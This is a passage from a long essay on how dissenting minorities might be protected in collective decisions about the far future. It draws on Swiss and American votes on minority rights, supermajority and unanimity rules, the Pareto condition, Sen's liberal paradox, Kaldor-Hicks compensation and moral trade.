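A campaign over a minority's rights can do harm whatever the result. Donovan (2013), in *Direct Democracy and Campaigns Against Minorities*, observes that voters choosing between candidates can consider parties, records and personalities, but voters deciding on a group's rights are largely judging the group. He adds that opponents often use such votes to reverse gains minorities have won in courts and legislatures. He and Caroline Tolbert also studied the campaigns of 2004, when several states voted on same-sex marriage. Donovan (2013), in *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?*, reports that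 hostility to gay and lesbian people grew that year among religious people in those states. However, voters in Washington, Maine and Maryland approved same-sex marriage in 2012, so a minority that loses repeatedly may not be a permanent one.

More recent votes show majorities using the ballot to protect rights. In *Dobbs* (2022) the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and voters in states as different as Vermont and Missouri have since added protections for it to their state constitutions. The law professors Murray and Shaw (2026), in *The Promise and Peril of Direct Democracy After Dobbs*, welcome these results but see "scant reason" to expect that popular votes will reliably protect unpopular groups. They cite California's 1964 vote to override the state's fair housing law. They conclude that one can judge direct democracy only alongside legislatures and courts, which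 may also ignore what most people want. Supporters of abortion rights were the majority in these votes, and the losing side included religious communities that regard abortion as killing, so the results don't show majorities making room for minorities.

### Swiss votes on religion and citizenship

The Swiss record is more directly about religion. In 1893 voters banned the slaughter of animals without prior stunning, which outlawed the traditional Jewish method. Switzerland also banned the Jesuits in the nineteenth century and, according to Swissinfo, lifted the ban only in 1973, after a national vote. On 29 November 2009, 58% of voters approved a constitutional ban on building minarets (Moeckli 2011, *Of Minarets and Foreign Criminals*). Turnout was 54%, so fewer than a third of eligible voters had supported it. Many European countries have recently had initiatives and referendums against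 religious, ethnic or sexual minorities (Merli 2020, *Illiberal Direct Democracy*).

Vatter and Danaci collected all 193 Swiss federal and cantonal votes on minorities' rights from 1960 to 2007 and compared each result with what parliament had decided. Voters agreed with parliament in 149 cases. In 41 cases they left the minority worse off than parliament's decision would have, and in three they left it better off.

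Nearly all the harm came from voters refusing to extend rights. They rejected or weakened 39 of 164 extensions, but in the 29 votes on reducing a minority's rights, they went further than parliament only twice. This might give some comfort to the traditionalists in the enhancement example, who want newborns left as they are, but less to a community that needs permission to do something new. However, the minaret ban, which came two years after the study's period, did take away a freedom that Muslims already had.

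The results also depended on the minority. Voters turned down 21 of 50 proposals to extend the rights of foreigners, but none of the 20 for disabled people. Of sixteen cantonal proposals for new rights for religious minorities, voters approved all twelve that recognised Christian or Jewish communities and rejected the other four. In each of those four votes, right-wing populist parties had campaigned on the claim that Muslims would benefit. Vatter and Danaci conclude that majorities are tolerant of groups they see as their own and much less so of groups they see as foreign. They also tested Madison's idea and found that neither a canton's population nor its social diversity, measured in several ways, made a significant difference.

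Language groups did much better. In a study cited by Vatter and Danaci, Christian Bolliger examined 525 national votes between 1874 and 2005 and found that the French- and Italian-speaking minorities were outvoted in well under a tenth of them. The political scientist Stojanović warns that counting such defeats poses major methodological problems.

Comparing voters with parliament may also understate the effect of referendums. Politicians who expect to lose a referendum can weaken a proposal or drop it, which leaves no popular defeat to record. Vatter and Danaci cite evidence that cantonal parliaments did this with proposals on the rights of religious minorities.

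The American studies have a different gap, because counting a minority's defeats doesn't show whether elected politicians would have treated it better. In *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, Hainmueller and Hangartner set out to fill this gap. They quote the economist John Matsusaka, who points out that legislatures passed almost all the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the American South, and that elected representatives interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

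Swiss municipalities made it possible to compare decisions by voters with decisions by elected councils, because each municipality decides whether to grant citizenship to its foreign residents. In the early 1990s nearly four fifths of them left the decision to voters, usually by a show of hands at a citizens' assembly. In 2003 the Federal Court ruled that secret ballots on applicants were unconstitutional. Rejected applicants had a right to appeal, so whoever rejected them had to give reasons, and voters in a secret ballot gave none. This and later rulings led about 600 municipalities to hand the decision to elected councils.

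Hainmueller and Hangartner followed about 1,400 Swiss municipalities from 1991 to 2009 and found that switching from popular votes to decisions by elected politicians raised naturalisation rates by about 60%. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so people could not have timed theirs to benefit. In the five years before the switch, rates in the municipalities that switched had followed a similar trend to rates elsewhere. The study is therefore much stronger evidence than a count of wins and losses.

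The increase was greatest in the most xenophobic municipalities and for the most marginalised groups. This fits earlier findings about popular votes. *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner 2013) found that an applicant's country of origin mattered more than any other characteristic, including language skills and integration. An earlier version (2011) reports about 40% more "no" votes for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for otherwise similar applicants from richer parts of northern and western Europe.

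Councillors may have been just as prejudiced as the voters, but they had to justify a rejection in public, and a court could overturn it if the justification was poor. So the comparison is partly between unexplained decisions and decisions that courts could review. It also involves people who, unlike the traditionalists, had no vote, and decisions about individuals rather than general rules.

### From votes on rights to verdicts on value

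This evidence counts against the view that minorities generally lose majority votes. On most questions, they won about as often as other people or did no worse than they would have if parliament had decided. Their losses came mostly in a few votes on serious matters such as citizenship, religious buildings and the language of their schools, and groups that the majority saw as foreign lost most heavily.

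A dissenting community could expect a similar pattern after a long reflection. It would probably agree with the majority about medicine and roads, but lose on the subject it cared about most. The majority might also see it as very foreign, more like Switzerland's Muslims than its French speakers, because it still rejected a conclusion that 83% of humanity had accepted after centuries of argument.

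A dissenting community would be worse off in one respect than Californian minorities, who did well largely because voters of every group wanted many of the same things. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that kind of agreement to fade once everyone has plenty. If it does, votes like those on the targeted propositions, which were rare in California, would become common. There might also be too few verdicts for wins and losses to even out.

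The motives might differ too. A minaret takes almost nothing from the people who vote against it, so it is natural to suspect prejudice behind the ban. But when the verdict is about common resources, whatever the dissenters keep is unavailable to the majority. People who bore a community no ill will might still overrule it because they wanted the galaxies for something else.

The best reason to doubt the comparison is that voters in a long reflection would have thought much harder. Dyck and Lascher observe that people often sign petitions in a hurry and in response to emotional appeals, and centuries of discussion should remove much prejudice. Experience with the Swiss councils suggests that having to give reasons also helps. But it helped there because councillors often had no respectable reason to reject a well-qualified applicant from Turkey, whereas the 83% would have a reason they considered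 excellent.

Many of these votes were also not final. Courts struck down California's 1964 measure and Proposition 187, Swiss voters readmitted the Jesuits, and American opinion on same-sex marriage changed within a decade. The traditionalists could hope that the majority would likewise change its mind about future newborns, but that would be too late for the children it had already enhanced.

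## Supermajority thresholds

Requiring more than a simple majority can make votes safer for dissenters. Ord suggested a large supermajority for choices that would close off many others. If a proposal passes only when at least a share q of voters support it, any group larger than 1 − q can stop it. The smallest such group, called a blocking minority, is just over a third of voters under a two-thirds rule and just over a tenth under a 90% rule.

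In the enhancement example, 17% of humanity are opposed, so they can block the verdict under a 90% rule but not under an 80% rule. The traditionalists make up only 2%, so to block it on their own they would need a threshold above 98%, and the forty monks would need one of practically 100%. The 90% rule protects the traditionalists only because another 15% of humanity mildly agrees with them. The majority needs to win over only 7 of those 15 percentage points, and people who care little about a question may be easy to persuade. Supermajority rules therefore protect large minorities, but protect small ones only while they have enough allies.

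### What the best threshold depends on

In 1962 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked what threshold a self-interested person would choose before knowing which votes lay ahead. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, considers both the harm a person can expect from decisions that others make against their interests and the time and effort of reaching agreement. The expected harm is greatest if anybody may act in the group's name. If any resident could order repairs to their own street at the taxpayers' expense, for example, the town would spend far too much on roads. The expected harm falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero when everyone must. The time and effort rise with the threshold, and very steeply near unanimity, where each voter can demand large concessions because the others need their consent.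 The best threshold is the one that minimizes the total of the expected harm and the effort of reaching agreement.

The invented figures below show how that threshold depends on the stakes.

| Share required | Expected harm | Cost of agreeing | Total | Total if harms are four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (plus one vote) | 40 | 5 | 45 | 165 |
| 67% | 24 | 8 | 32 | 104 |
| 80% | 12 | 14 | 26 | 62 |
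| 90% | 5 | 30 | 35 | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The best threshold is 80% with the smaller harms and 90% with the larger ones. Buchanan and Tullock likewise thought people would want near-unanimity where a vote could take away their basic rights or property, and would accept a lower threshold for routine business. They saw nothing special about 51%, which would stand out only if one of the two cost curves bent sharply at the halfway point.

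A society with centuries to decide might be able to use very high thresholds. *The Rule of Unanimity*, the book's next chapter, concludes that if reaching agreement took almost no time or effort, a rational person would always want everyone's consent. But extra time doesn't help much with voters who withhold their consent to get better terms.

The model also assumes that people don't know which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock admit that it has little relevance to a society split into racial or religious blocs, one of which is clearly dominant. Once the 83% knew they were the majority, they would have no selfish reason to accept a 90% rule. Dissenting communities would therefore do best to get a threshold agreed before the reflection shows who is in the majority.

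Failing to act can hurt people too. In 1969 the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor showed that if wrongful action and wrongful inaction are equally bad, simple majority rule is best. It gives someone who doesn't know which voter they will be the highest chance of getting their way, because the larger side always wins, whereas a higher threshold sometimes lets the smaller side win. If five voters each decide by tossing a coin, a given voter gets their way 69% of the time under simple majority rule, 62.5% of the time if action requires four votes, and 53% if it requires all five.

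The answer changes if the two mistakes are not equally bad. Suppose a share p of people support a proposal and gain 1 each, while each opponent loses k. The total gain is p and the total loss is k(1 − p), so the proposal does more good than harm only if

p > k/(1 + k).

If opponents lose as much as supporters gain (k = 1), the proposal needs a simple majority, as in the Rae-Taylor theorem. If opponents lose three times as much, it needs 75% support, and if they lose nine times as much, it needs 90%.

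When opponents differ, k is their average loss. Suppose the 15% who mildly oppose enhancement would lose 0.2 each, and the traditionalists, who make up 2%, would lose 20 each. The average is then about 2.5 and the right threshold is 72%, which the 83% in favor exceed. If the traditionalists would instead lose 100 each, the average is about 12 and the threshold rises to 92%. The right threshold therefore depends heavily on how strongly the traditionalists feel, and whoever sets it has to guess that in advance.

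Irreversible verdicts tend to have a high k. Suppose a mistaken act does harm for ninety years, while a mistaken delay loses ten years of benefit because the next vote corrects it. Then k is 9 and the threshold should be 90%. This reasoning holds only if the delay is easier to repair than the act, which may not be true of enhancement. When refusing is as irreversible as acting, irreversibility gives no reason to favour the default.

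In *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988), the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff argued for a 64% threshold to address the instability that Miller had defended. In their model, each voter prefers whichever policy is closest to their own ideal, and those ideals are spread fairly smoothly around a middle, with no separate camps. No rival policy can then win 64% of the vote against the average voter's ideal, so a 64% rule guarantees at least one policy that can last.

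This does little for the traditionalists, because a verdict with 83% support easily clears 64%. The model also rules out separate camps, which a society with a permanent minority may well have. Even the instability can survive a 64% rule. The three equal groups in the last section, who were dividing 100 among themselves, could keep breaking up one another's deals because any two of them have 67% of the votes.

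### Whoever likes the default

McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that simple majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other rule, because it makes a bad outcome easiest to overturn. Suppose eight voters form groups of three, three and two. If a proposal needs five votes, any two groups can pass it, so the group of two has as much bargaining power as either larger group. If it needs six, the two larger groups can still pass it together, but the group of two becomes powerless, because it can neither block a proposal nor pass one with only one of the larger groups.

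If the threshold rises to seven, all three groups must agree, and any group that likes the existing arrangement can keep it. McGann adds that a group may even defend a default it dislikes, for fear that one change will lead to worse ones. Laing and Slotznick observed this behaviour in a 1987 experiment. The effects of a default may also change while the law stays the same. A rule against redesigning newborns does little harm when hardly any improvements are possible, but centuries later it might shut children out of most kinds of work. The supermajority needed to repeal it would be just as hard to assemble.

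In her book *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg also criticises supermajority rules for their bias towards the status quo, though she recognises why people want them. In 2008 Californians ended same-sex couples' right to marry with 52.3% of the vote, so even a 55% threshold would have blocked the change.

McGann's case for simple majorities, like Miller's, depends on shifting coalitions, so it doesn't help the traditionalists against a bloc of 83%. A high threshold is still clearly better for a large permanent minority that likes the default, but it is worse for one that wants something changed.

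California shows both effects. *Are There Winners and Losers?* (Hajnal and Louch, 2001) examines how higher thresholds would have affected 141 citizens' initiatives since 1970. Of these, 59 passed, but only 42 would have passed with a 55% threshold, 27 with 60%, and 9 with two thirds. The two-thirds rule would have stopped every successful initiative that targeted racial and ethnic minorities, including those on illegal immigration and affirmative action. It would also have stopped many that minorities supported, which were more common because Californians of different groups usually voted alike. Yet in a 1997 poll most Latino, Black and Asian American respondents favoured a two-thirds rule. They may have thought that a few serious defeats outweighed many ordinary wins, which is reasonable if k is large.

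Florida requires 60% of the vote to pass a constitutional amendment. In 2024 about 57% of voters supported an amendment to protect abortion rights, so it failed and the state kept its ban on most abortions after six weeks. Religious opponents of abortion could say the threshold protected them from a majority they thought badly mistaken. But the amendment's supporters could say it let a minority impose its convictions on women who don't share them. The threshold protects whichever side agrees with the existing law.

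Politicians can therefore use thresholds to win a particular fight. In 2023, while an abortion-rights initiative was heading for the ballot, Ohio's legislature asked voters to raise the threshold for constitutional amendments from 50% to 60%. One sponsor said the proposal was "100% about keeping a radical, pro-abortion amendment out of our constitution" (Matsusaka 2025, *Direct Democracy Backsliding, 1955–2024*). Voters rejected the higher threshold in August and approved the abortion amendment in November. Matsusaka counted 13 proposals by state legislatures since 1955 to make ballot measures harder to approve. However, he found little evidence that legislatures generally restrict initiatives for such tactical reasons, and some legislators may distrust lawmaking by popular vote.

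Voters often refuse to bind themselves in this way. Edwards's *Voters approve two measures to expand the initiative and referendum process* reports that in November 2026 North Dakota and South Dakota rejected a 60% requirement for constitutional amendments, and Utah rejected one for initiatives that raise taxes. Voters seem more willing to bind politicians. On the same day Iowans approved a two-thirds requirement for their legislature to raise income tax, according to Byrne's *How statewide ballot measure results compare with candidate results* (2026). Missourians required 80% of both chambers, followed by another popular vote, before legislators can change a law or amendment that citizens have initiated. With most votes counted, KBIA's *Missouri voters support Amendment 6* (2026) put support for that rule at close to 60%, far below the 80% required of legislators. ProPublica's *Missouri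 Voters Just Made It Much Harder for Lawmakers* points out that the rule covers the state's 2024 amendment on abortion rights and leaves opponents of abortion without a clear way to try again. In Florida, by contrast, a high threshold had helped opponents of abortion.

### Repeated votes, separate majorities and irreversible acts

To guard against haste, a majority could instead have to win the same vote several times, years apart. Suppose support for a proposal fluctuates, giving it a 30% chance of winning a simple majority on any given day. If it must win three votes ten years apart, and the swings in support are independent, its chance of passing falls below 3%. A proposal with steady 83% support would still pass, but twenty years after the first vote. The traditionalists would have two more decades to raise unenhanced children and change people's minds. American opinion on same-sex marriage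 shifted in less time than that, though opinion after centuries of reflection might be much harder to move.

Concurrent majorities are a different safeguard, under which a proposal needs a majority in each of several parts of society. In August 2026 Missourians voted on Amendment 4, which would have required constitutional amendments proposed by citizens to win in all eight of the state's congressional districts. KIRO 7's *Missouri proposal would create nation's toughest standard for citizen-led constitutional amendments* reports that recent initiatives on abortion, marijuana, sports betting and Medicaid, all of which passed with 53% or less, would have failed under this rule. The sponsor, Ed Lewis, thought constitutional changes should have broad acceptance, and complained that campaigners ran up large majorities in St. Louis and Kansas City for proposals that lost in most of the rest of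 the state. Voters rejected the amendment by more than four to one, but they weren't necessarily rejecting the principle, since the legislature had exempted its own proposals, which would still have needed only a statewide majority.

If equal numbers vote in each of eight districts, half of one district is about 6% of the state's voters. A minority of that size could block an amendment if its members all lived in the same district, but a minority of 49% spread evenly across the state could not. This rule is one way to protect a community of 2% without a 98% threshold. In a world of ten billion people divided into fifty regions of 200 million each, the traditionalists could block the verdict if slightly more than half of them lived in one region, but not if they were scattered across all fifty.

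Every other regional majority would have the same power, though. If a proposal had a 95% chance of passing in each of fifty regions, and the results were independent, it would pass in all of them only about 8% of the time. Regional vetoes can also protect people who oppress others. John C. Calhoun, the South Carolina politician who developed the theory of concurrent majorities in the 1840s, defended slavery. Equal numbers of Northern and Southern states in the Senate gave the South a veto of this kind until the 1850s.

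The long reflection's proponents would probably prefer to keep high thresholds for irreversible acts and let simple majorities decide the rest. Society could keep changing its taxes and schools while it waited for wide agreement about the human genome. This fits the arithmetic, since k is often highest for acts that nobody can undo. But a community can still lose a great deal through ordinary laws, as the Mormons did over polygamy, and people will disagree about which acts are irreversible. If a simple majority decides, the 83% can classify enhancement as reversible by arguing that the changes could one day be removed. If that decision also needs 90%, the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case. If the majority must prove that an act is reversible, 11% can stop almost anything by denying it. If the dissenters must prove that it is irreversible, they will never have the votes.

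## Unanimity and the Pareto condition

Forty monks could block a verdict by themselves only if the verdict required everyone's consent. The best-known defender of a unanimity rule is the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who had reason to sympathise with people who offend the majority. He campaigned for contraception, opposed organised Christianity, and went to prison for two months over a talk he gave in 1908 (Thomas, 2023, *Knut Wicksell*).

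### Wicksell's case for consent

In an 1896 essay quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), Wicksell called it "a blatant injustice" to make people pay for an activity that doesn't further their interests or even works against them. He proposed that parliament vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and pass the package only if nearly everybody agreed. He argued that if a project is worth more than it costs, there must be some way to divide the cost so that everyone comes out ahead, and that if nobody can find one, the project isn't worth having.

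Suppose a project costs 90 and is worth 80 to one taxpayer, 40 to a second and nothing to a third. If each pays 30, the first two gain and can outvote the third, who loses 30. If they instead pay 60, 30 and nothing, nobody loses. Now suppose the project is worth only 50 to the first taxpayer and 35 to the second. Its total value is 85, so any division of the cost would leave someone worse off, but a majority would still pass it if each paid 30.

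Wicksell expected his rule to enlarge the state, because people would stop opposing useful projects once they were sure they would never pay more than they had agreed to. He also had a precedent in Sweden, where, Thomas notes, farmers could veto new taxes but otherwise had no representation in parliament.

The same approach would work for some verdicts of a long reflection. A majority that wanted to devote galaxies to pure bliss could use galaxies from its own share, which would satisfy a community that objected only to losing resources.

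### A test and a voting rule

Wicksell's rule is meant to let through only what economists call Pareto improvements, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change from y to x is a Pareto improvement if

x ≿ᵢ y for every person i, and x ≻ⱼ y for at least one person j,

where ≿ᵢ means "is at least as good as, in person i's view" and ≻ⱼ means "is better than, in person j's view". The Pareto condition is a requirement on how a society ranks outcomes. In its weak form, if everyone prefers x to y, society must rank x above y. This seems hard to reject, and by itself it protects nobody, because it is silent whenever people disagree. Dissenters would get protection only from the much stronger rule that society may make no change except a Pareto improvement.

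Even that stronger rule differs from unanimity voting. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could check whether a change was a Pareto improvement without holding a vote, whereas under a unanimity rule each party can vote strategically. A proposal that gives the majority a benefit of 10 and a small community a benefit of 1 is a Pareto improvement, but the community might vote against it in the hope of being offered 4. A community might also vote for something that harms it, through error or under pressure.

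In practice, no observer knows everyone's preferences, and people have reasons to hide them. In 1919, Wicksell's student Erik Lindahl described an ideal arrangement in which each citizen pays a personal price equal to the benefit they get from a little more of a public service. Filoso (2026), in *The Impossible Unanimity*, points out that this works only if people report their benefits truthfully, and that anyone who expects to enjoy the service anyway can save money by understating their benefit.

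Requiring unanimity on everything would also block many proposals that nearly everyone wants. Suppose 100 communities must all accept a proposal, and each accepts it independently with probability p. The chance that all of them accept is p¹⁰⁰, or about 37% if p is 0.99 and about 0.6% if p is 0.95. For an even chance of success, each community would have to be 99.3% likely to accept. A single refusal keeps the default in force, however badly it suits the other ninety-nine. Unanimity would be more likely if the communities thought alike, but permanent minorities don't think like the rest.

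According to Wagner's *Knut Wicksell and Contemporary Political Economy*, Wicksell treated unanimity as a principle rather than a practical rule. For actual votes he suggested thresholds such as three quarters or seven eighths, which give up some protection to make agreement easier. If approval from 88 of the 100 communities is enough, a proposal that each accepts with probability 0.95 passes more than 99% of the time. But up to twelve communities can lose each vote, and they may be the same twelve every time.

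### Worse off than what?

A rule that nobody may end up worse off also needs a starting point to compare against. The rule protects whoever benefits from that starting point, because nobody can take away their advantage without their consent. For example, abolishing slavery without compensating slaveholders is not a Pareto improvement, because it leaves the slaveholders worse off.

Wicksell saw the difficulty, and Filoso quotes his remark that it would be "absurd to speak of a just part of an unjust whole." Wicksell wanted to correct the distribution of property first, through inheritance taxes and land reform, and rely on consent only afterwards. But the rich would lose by the correction and could veto it, so somebody would have to impose the fair starting point without unanimous consent. Filoso describes how two later economists dealt with this problem. Richard Musgrave accepted coercion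 for redistribution and kept Wicksell's approach for public services. James Buchanan kept consent but applied it to the choice of constitutional rules, and no longer required a just distribution first.

A long reflection has at least four candidate starting points, and the result in the enhancement example depends on which one is used. The example compares the full verdict with a compromise that exempts the traditionalists' children. In this example's invented ratings, the traditionalists rate the verdict at 5 out of 100 and the exemption at only 40, because exempt children would still grow up in a world built for enhanced ones. For simplicity, the example leaves out the 15% who are mildly opposed and assumes that the majority prefers both proposals to every starting point.

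| Starting point | The traditionalists' situation | Their rating | Is the verdict an improvement? | Is the exemption an improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present | Nobody enhances newborns | 60 | No | No |
| Continued drift | Other families gradually take up enhancement, and nothing guarantees the community's freedom to refuse | 30 | No | Yes |
| Equal division | The community runs its own affairs with 2% of all resources, more than it now owns | 50 | No | No |
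| No cooperation | The community fights for everything, with a 2% chance of winning | 2 | Yes | Yes |

If the Pareto condition uses the present as its baseline, traditionalists who make up 2% of humanity can block changes to everybody's children. If the baseline is a war that the traditionalists would almost certainly lose, they count as better off even when the majority redesigns the minds of traditionalists' children, because the war would be slightly worse for them.

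The present is a useful baseline because people can observe it and have built their lives around it. But it includes the results of past injustices, and a reflection that lasts for centuries has no single present, so someone would have to pick a date. Drift is a more realistic baseline, because the world would go on changing without a verdict. It has to be forecast, though, and each side would favour the forecast that made its own proposal look generous.

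Comparing a deal with what would happen without cooperation explains why rivals might make one. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that groups with different values may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for winner-takes-all control. But as a standard of fairness, this comparison rewards strength. It also rewards anyone who can make the fight worse, because a worse alternative makes a worse offer count as an improvement. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future* warns that the future could lose much of its value to threats, which might be hard to prevent.

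Equal division looks fairest, but shares can be equal per person or per community. Forty monks would get one part in 250 million if the galaxies were divided equally among ten billion people, and one part in a hundred if they were divided equally among a hundred communities, with the monks counted as one. For distant galaxies, equal division per person is probably still the best of the four starting points. Nobody owns those galaxies yet, so an early agreement to share them wouldn't require the rich to give up property, and it would avoid much of Wicksell's circle. Equal division helps less with decisions such as whether to remake the human genome, where the parties disagree about what should happen to everyone.

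### The Prude and the Lewd

Even with an agreed starting point, almost no change would be a Pareto improvement if people's preferences about how others live all count. The traditionalists think enhancement is gravely wrong no matter whose child it is, so they lose when the majority enhances its own children. The majority thinks unenhanced children are victims, so it loses something if it grants an exemption. Strangers with no stake in the matter can also block a change. If each of ten billion people independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of minding a new monastery, the chance that nobody minds is about one in 22,000.

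Preferences about other people's lives can also make private choice conflict with the Pareto condition, even in its weak form. The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that no procedure for turning individual preferences into a social choice can meet three requirements at once. It must work whatever preferences people have, satisfy the Pareto condition, and give at least two people the final say over some private matter each.

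Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one pornographic book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it, because he thinks that would be more dangerous. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would get even more enjoyment from the thought of Prude having to read it.

- Prude's ranking is: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.
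- Lewd's ranking is: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it.

If Prude decides what Prude reads, "nobody" beats "Prude". If Lewd decides what Lewd reads, "Lewd" beats "nobody". But both prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so by the Pareto condition "Prude" beats "Lewd". The ranking forms a cycle, so whichever outcome society picks, another beats it. If each follows his own taste, Lewd reads the book, although both would rather Prude did.

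One response is to ignore preferences about other people's lives. Prude's wish to keep the book from Lewd and Lewd's wish to corrupt Prude then no longer count, so Lewd reads it and the conflict disappears. This would protect the monks from neighbours who merely dislike monasteries. But Benjamin Lay's objection to slavery was also a preference about how other people lived, and a long reflection is supposed to produce moral convictions of that kind. No one can dismiss the majority's concern for unenhanced children as meddling without first deciding whether those children are being harmed, and the two sides disagree about that.

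Another response is to let people contract out of their rights. The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that a person should give up a right when insisting on it would backfire. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, which Prude likes even less, so Prude waives his right and reads it himself. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a version of the story in which the two agree to this. If both consent freely, the result hardly seems illiberal. But once Lewd has kept his side of the bargain, Prude would do best to leave the book unopened, so somebody would have to watch him read. The solution also assumes that people are entitled to trade the right in question, and traditionalist parents might think they have no authority to bargain away their child's unaltered mind.

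People could instead apply the Pareto condition only when they choose general rules. Prude and Lewd might both prefer a society where everyone controls their own reading, even though each will sometimes hate the result. This is the most useful reply for dissenting communities because it protects private choices from case-by-case bargaining. However, some changes that everybody wants won't happen, and people still have to agree on what is private.

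A more tolerant society might never face the paradox, since the theorem requires only that conflicting preferences be possible. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that republicans can't easily take this way out, because they understand freedom as protection from other people's arbitrary power. A community that is left alone only because its neighbours don't care about it lacks that protection. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can arise even if a theory of rights allows individuals to understand the same events differently, as religious and secular people often do. Some people had hoped that allowing for these differences might soften the conflict.

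### Compensation that nobody pays

Economists in the 1930s had a similar problem, because almost every policy hurts somebody. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* traces one influential answer to a dispute over the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and cost landlords money. Roy Harrod argued that saying the gains exceeded the landlords' losses required treating everyone affected as equal in some sense, an assumption that Lionel Robbins considered unwarranted. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor replied that no such comparison was necessary, because a change was an improvement if the gainers could more than compensate the losers, whether or not they did. John Hicks developed the idea, which economists now call the Kaldor-Hicks test.

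Suppose that out of every hundred people, the 83 who support enhancement would each pay up to 100 for the verdict. The 15 who are mildly opposed would each need at least 20 to accept it, and the two traditionalists would each need at least 2,000. The supporters value the verdict at 8,300 in total and could compensate everyone else for 4,300. If they pay, the result is a Pareto improvement. If they don't, the verdict still passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, but each traditionalist bears an uncompensated loss of 2,000.

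Friedman objects in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics* that the test only hides the comparison it was meant to avoid. When no money changes hands, some people gain and others lose, so anyone who calls the result good must still judge that the gains matter more than the losses.

The result of the test also depends on how one measures the loss. If the measure is how much the traditionalists would pay to stop the verdict, rather than how much they would accept to put up with it, their wealth limits the figure. A poor community might be able to raise only 500 per person, so its loss would look a quarter as large. If even one traditionalist would accept no sum, however large, the supporters can't compensate everyone even in theory, and the verdict fails the test.

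## Compensation and moral trade

The supporters of enhancement could actually compensate the traditionalists, whereas the Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that they be able to. They might offer money, or they might offer to change something else the traditionalists care about. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) examines exchanges that are possible only because the parties' moral views differ.

In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities in poor countries but eats meat, because it is slightly more convenient and he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that he will become a vegetarian if she gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither changes the other's mind. Paul gives up a small convenience, and several hundred dollars a year go to the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering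 at a modest cost.

People who want opposite things can trade too. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a campaign for it. Both would do better if they each sent the money to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The trade can work even if they disagree about some of the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each sees the two donations as worth a net $500 to their own cause. Sending $2,000 to Oxfam is then better as long as a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

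This trade stops two people from wasting money fighting each other, but Congress still has to vote on the bill. Similarly, the two sides in the enhancement example could agree to stop campaigning, but newborns would still be either enhanced or not. To make the verdict acceptable to the traditionalists, the majority has to give them something they value more than what they lose.

### Dividing the galaxies

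Forethought's essay on convergence describes such a trade over galaxies. Suppose most people hold common-sense moral views, on which one flourishing galaxy achieves nearly everything worth having. A much smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible and so always value having another galaxy. The majority could keep the Milky Way and give the utilitarians every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

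The majority would agree to the full swap only if it cared very little about the other galaxies. Suppose the utilitarians start with 2% of every galaxy, and each group's satisfaction is proportional to what it owns. The majority already has 98% of everything it values, so it gains from the full swap only if the Milky Way accounts for more than 98% of what it cares about. If the Milky Way accounts for only 95%, a smaller trade still works. The majority could give the utilitarians up to 38% of the other galaxies in return for their 2% of the Milky Way without becoming worse off. The utilitarians would then own up to 40% of the other galaxies instead of 2%.

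Groups can have reason to trade because they want different places, but also because they differ over timing and risk. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention groups that want rocky planets to live on and groups that want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some people will want resources soon, perhaps to help those already alive, while others can wait. People may also differ in how much risk they will accept, which matters because even a very advanced society might not know whether aliens had already settled a distant galaxy.

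Sometimes the same resources can serve two views at once. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise, which could suit each group better than getting half the resources for itself. In the enhancement example, a treatment that people could choose for themselves at eighteen might similarly serve both sides. If it worked nearly as well as enhancement at birth, the majority would get most of the benefit it wanted, and traditionalist parents would not have to let their newborns be enhanced.

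People who hold other views may have almost nothing to trade with each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Annie and Bob, who both think spiritual worship is very important but worship different gods, and nobody can worship both at once. Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Moorhouse and MacAskill think either believer would probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than from one with the other believer, even though Annie and Bob seem to have more in common. A religious community might therefore bargain more easily with indifferent neighbours than with a rival branch of its own faith. Groups that each want as much of the universe as possible for one very particular purpose are also likely to gain little from trading with each other.

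Even where both sides would gain, they have to trust each other. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, though they could agree to occasional checks or put money in escrow that a cheater would forfeit. She would find it harder to know whether Paul would have given up meat anyway, in which case she is paying for nothing. Ord thinks contract law can't solve this problem, and that long agreements make it worse because people can't predict what they would have done years later without the agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make contracts unbreakable and to find many deals that people would miss, but an unbreakable contract can't show what someone would have done without it.

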